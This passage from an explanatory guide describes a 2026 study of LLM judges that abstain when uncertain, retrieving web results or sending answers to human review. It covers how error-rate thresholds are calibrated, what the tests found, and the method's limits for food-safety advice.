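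### Judges that can abstain

One reply to these problems is to let the judge withhold its verdict when it is uncertain. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. The judge assesses an answer without a source. The program accepts the verdict if the judge's token probabilities show low enough uncertainty.
2. Otherwise, the program searches the web with the original question, gives the judge the top three results and asks again.
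3. If the uncertainty is still too high, the judge abstains and the program marks the answer for human review.

The program chooses the two uncertainty thresholds using labelled examples. For each pair of thresholds, it counts how many verdicts it would have accepted and how many of those would have been wrong. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate, much like the bounds for clean trials in exploratory testing. It picks the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this bound below the team's target.

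In tests of four judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions, the average error rate among accepted verdicts never exceeded the target. Web searches greatly increased the number of verdicts in some tests. On a set of real search questions with a 20% error target, they raised the share of answers one judge ruled on from 7% to 82%. When the researchers repeated the searches for two question sets three months later, many results had changed, but the error rates remained below the targets.

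A 20% error rate is too high for food safety, but with a 5% target, the judges' best coverage in any test was 21%, and it was close to zero on the two harder question sets. Larger judges would probably cover more, but the method needs token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal.

The guarantee also applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the program searches many pairs to find the best one. Badshah and colleagues offer a more conservative version that accounts for this search. In the main experiments, another language model supplied the "correct" verdicts by comparing answers with references, so its mistakes affect the measured error rates. As with the fault-rate correction, the labelled examples have to resemble the outputs that the judge will later evaluate.

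The target can be misleading when faults are rare. If 5% of recipes are faulty, a judge that passes every recipe is wrong only 5% of the time but catches none of the faulty ones. A team that wants to prevent bad storage advice should set a separate limit on how many faulty recipes the judge may pass. If the judge can meet that limit only by abstaining on most recipes that mention leftovers, a person must read those recipes, or the application can replace the generated advice with the relevant sentences from the guide.
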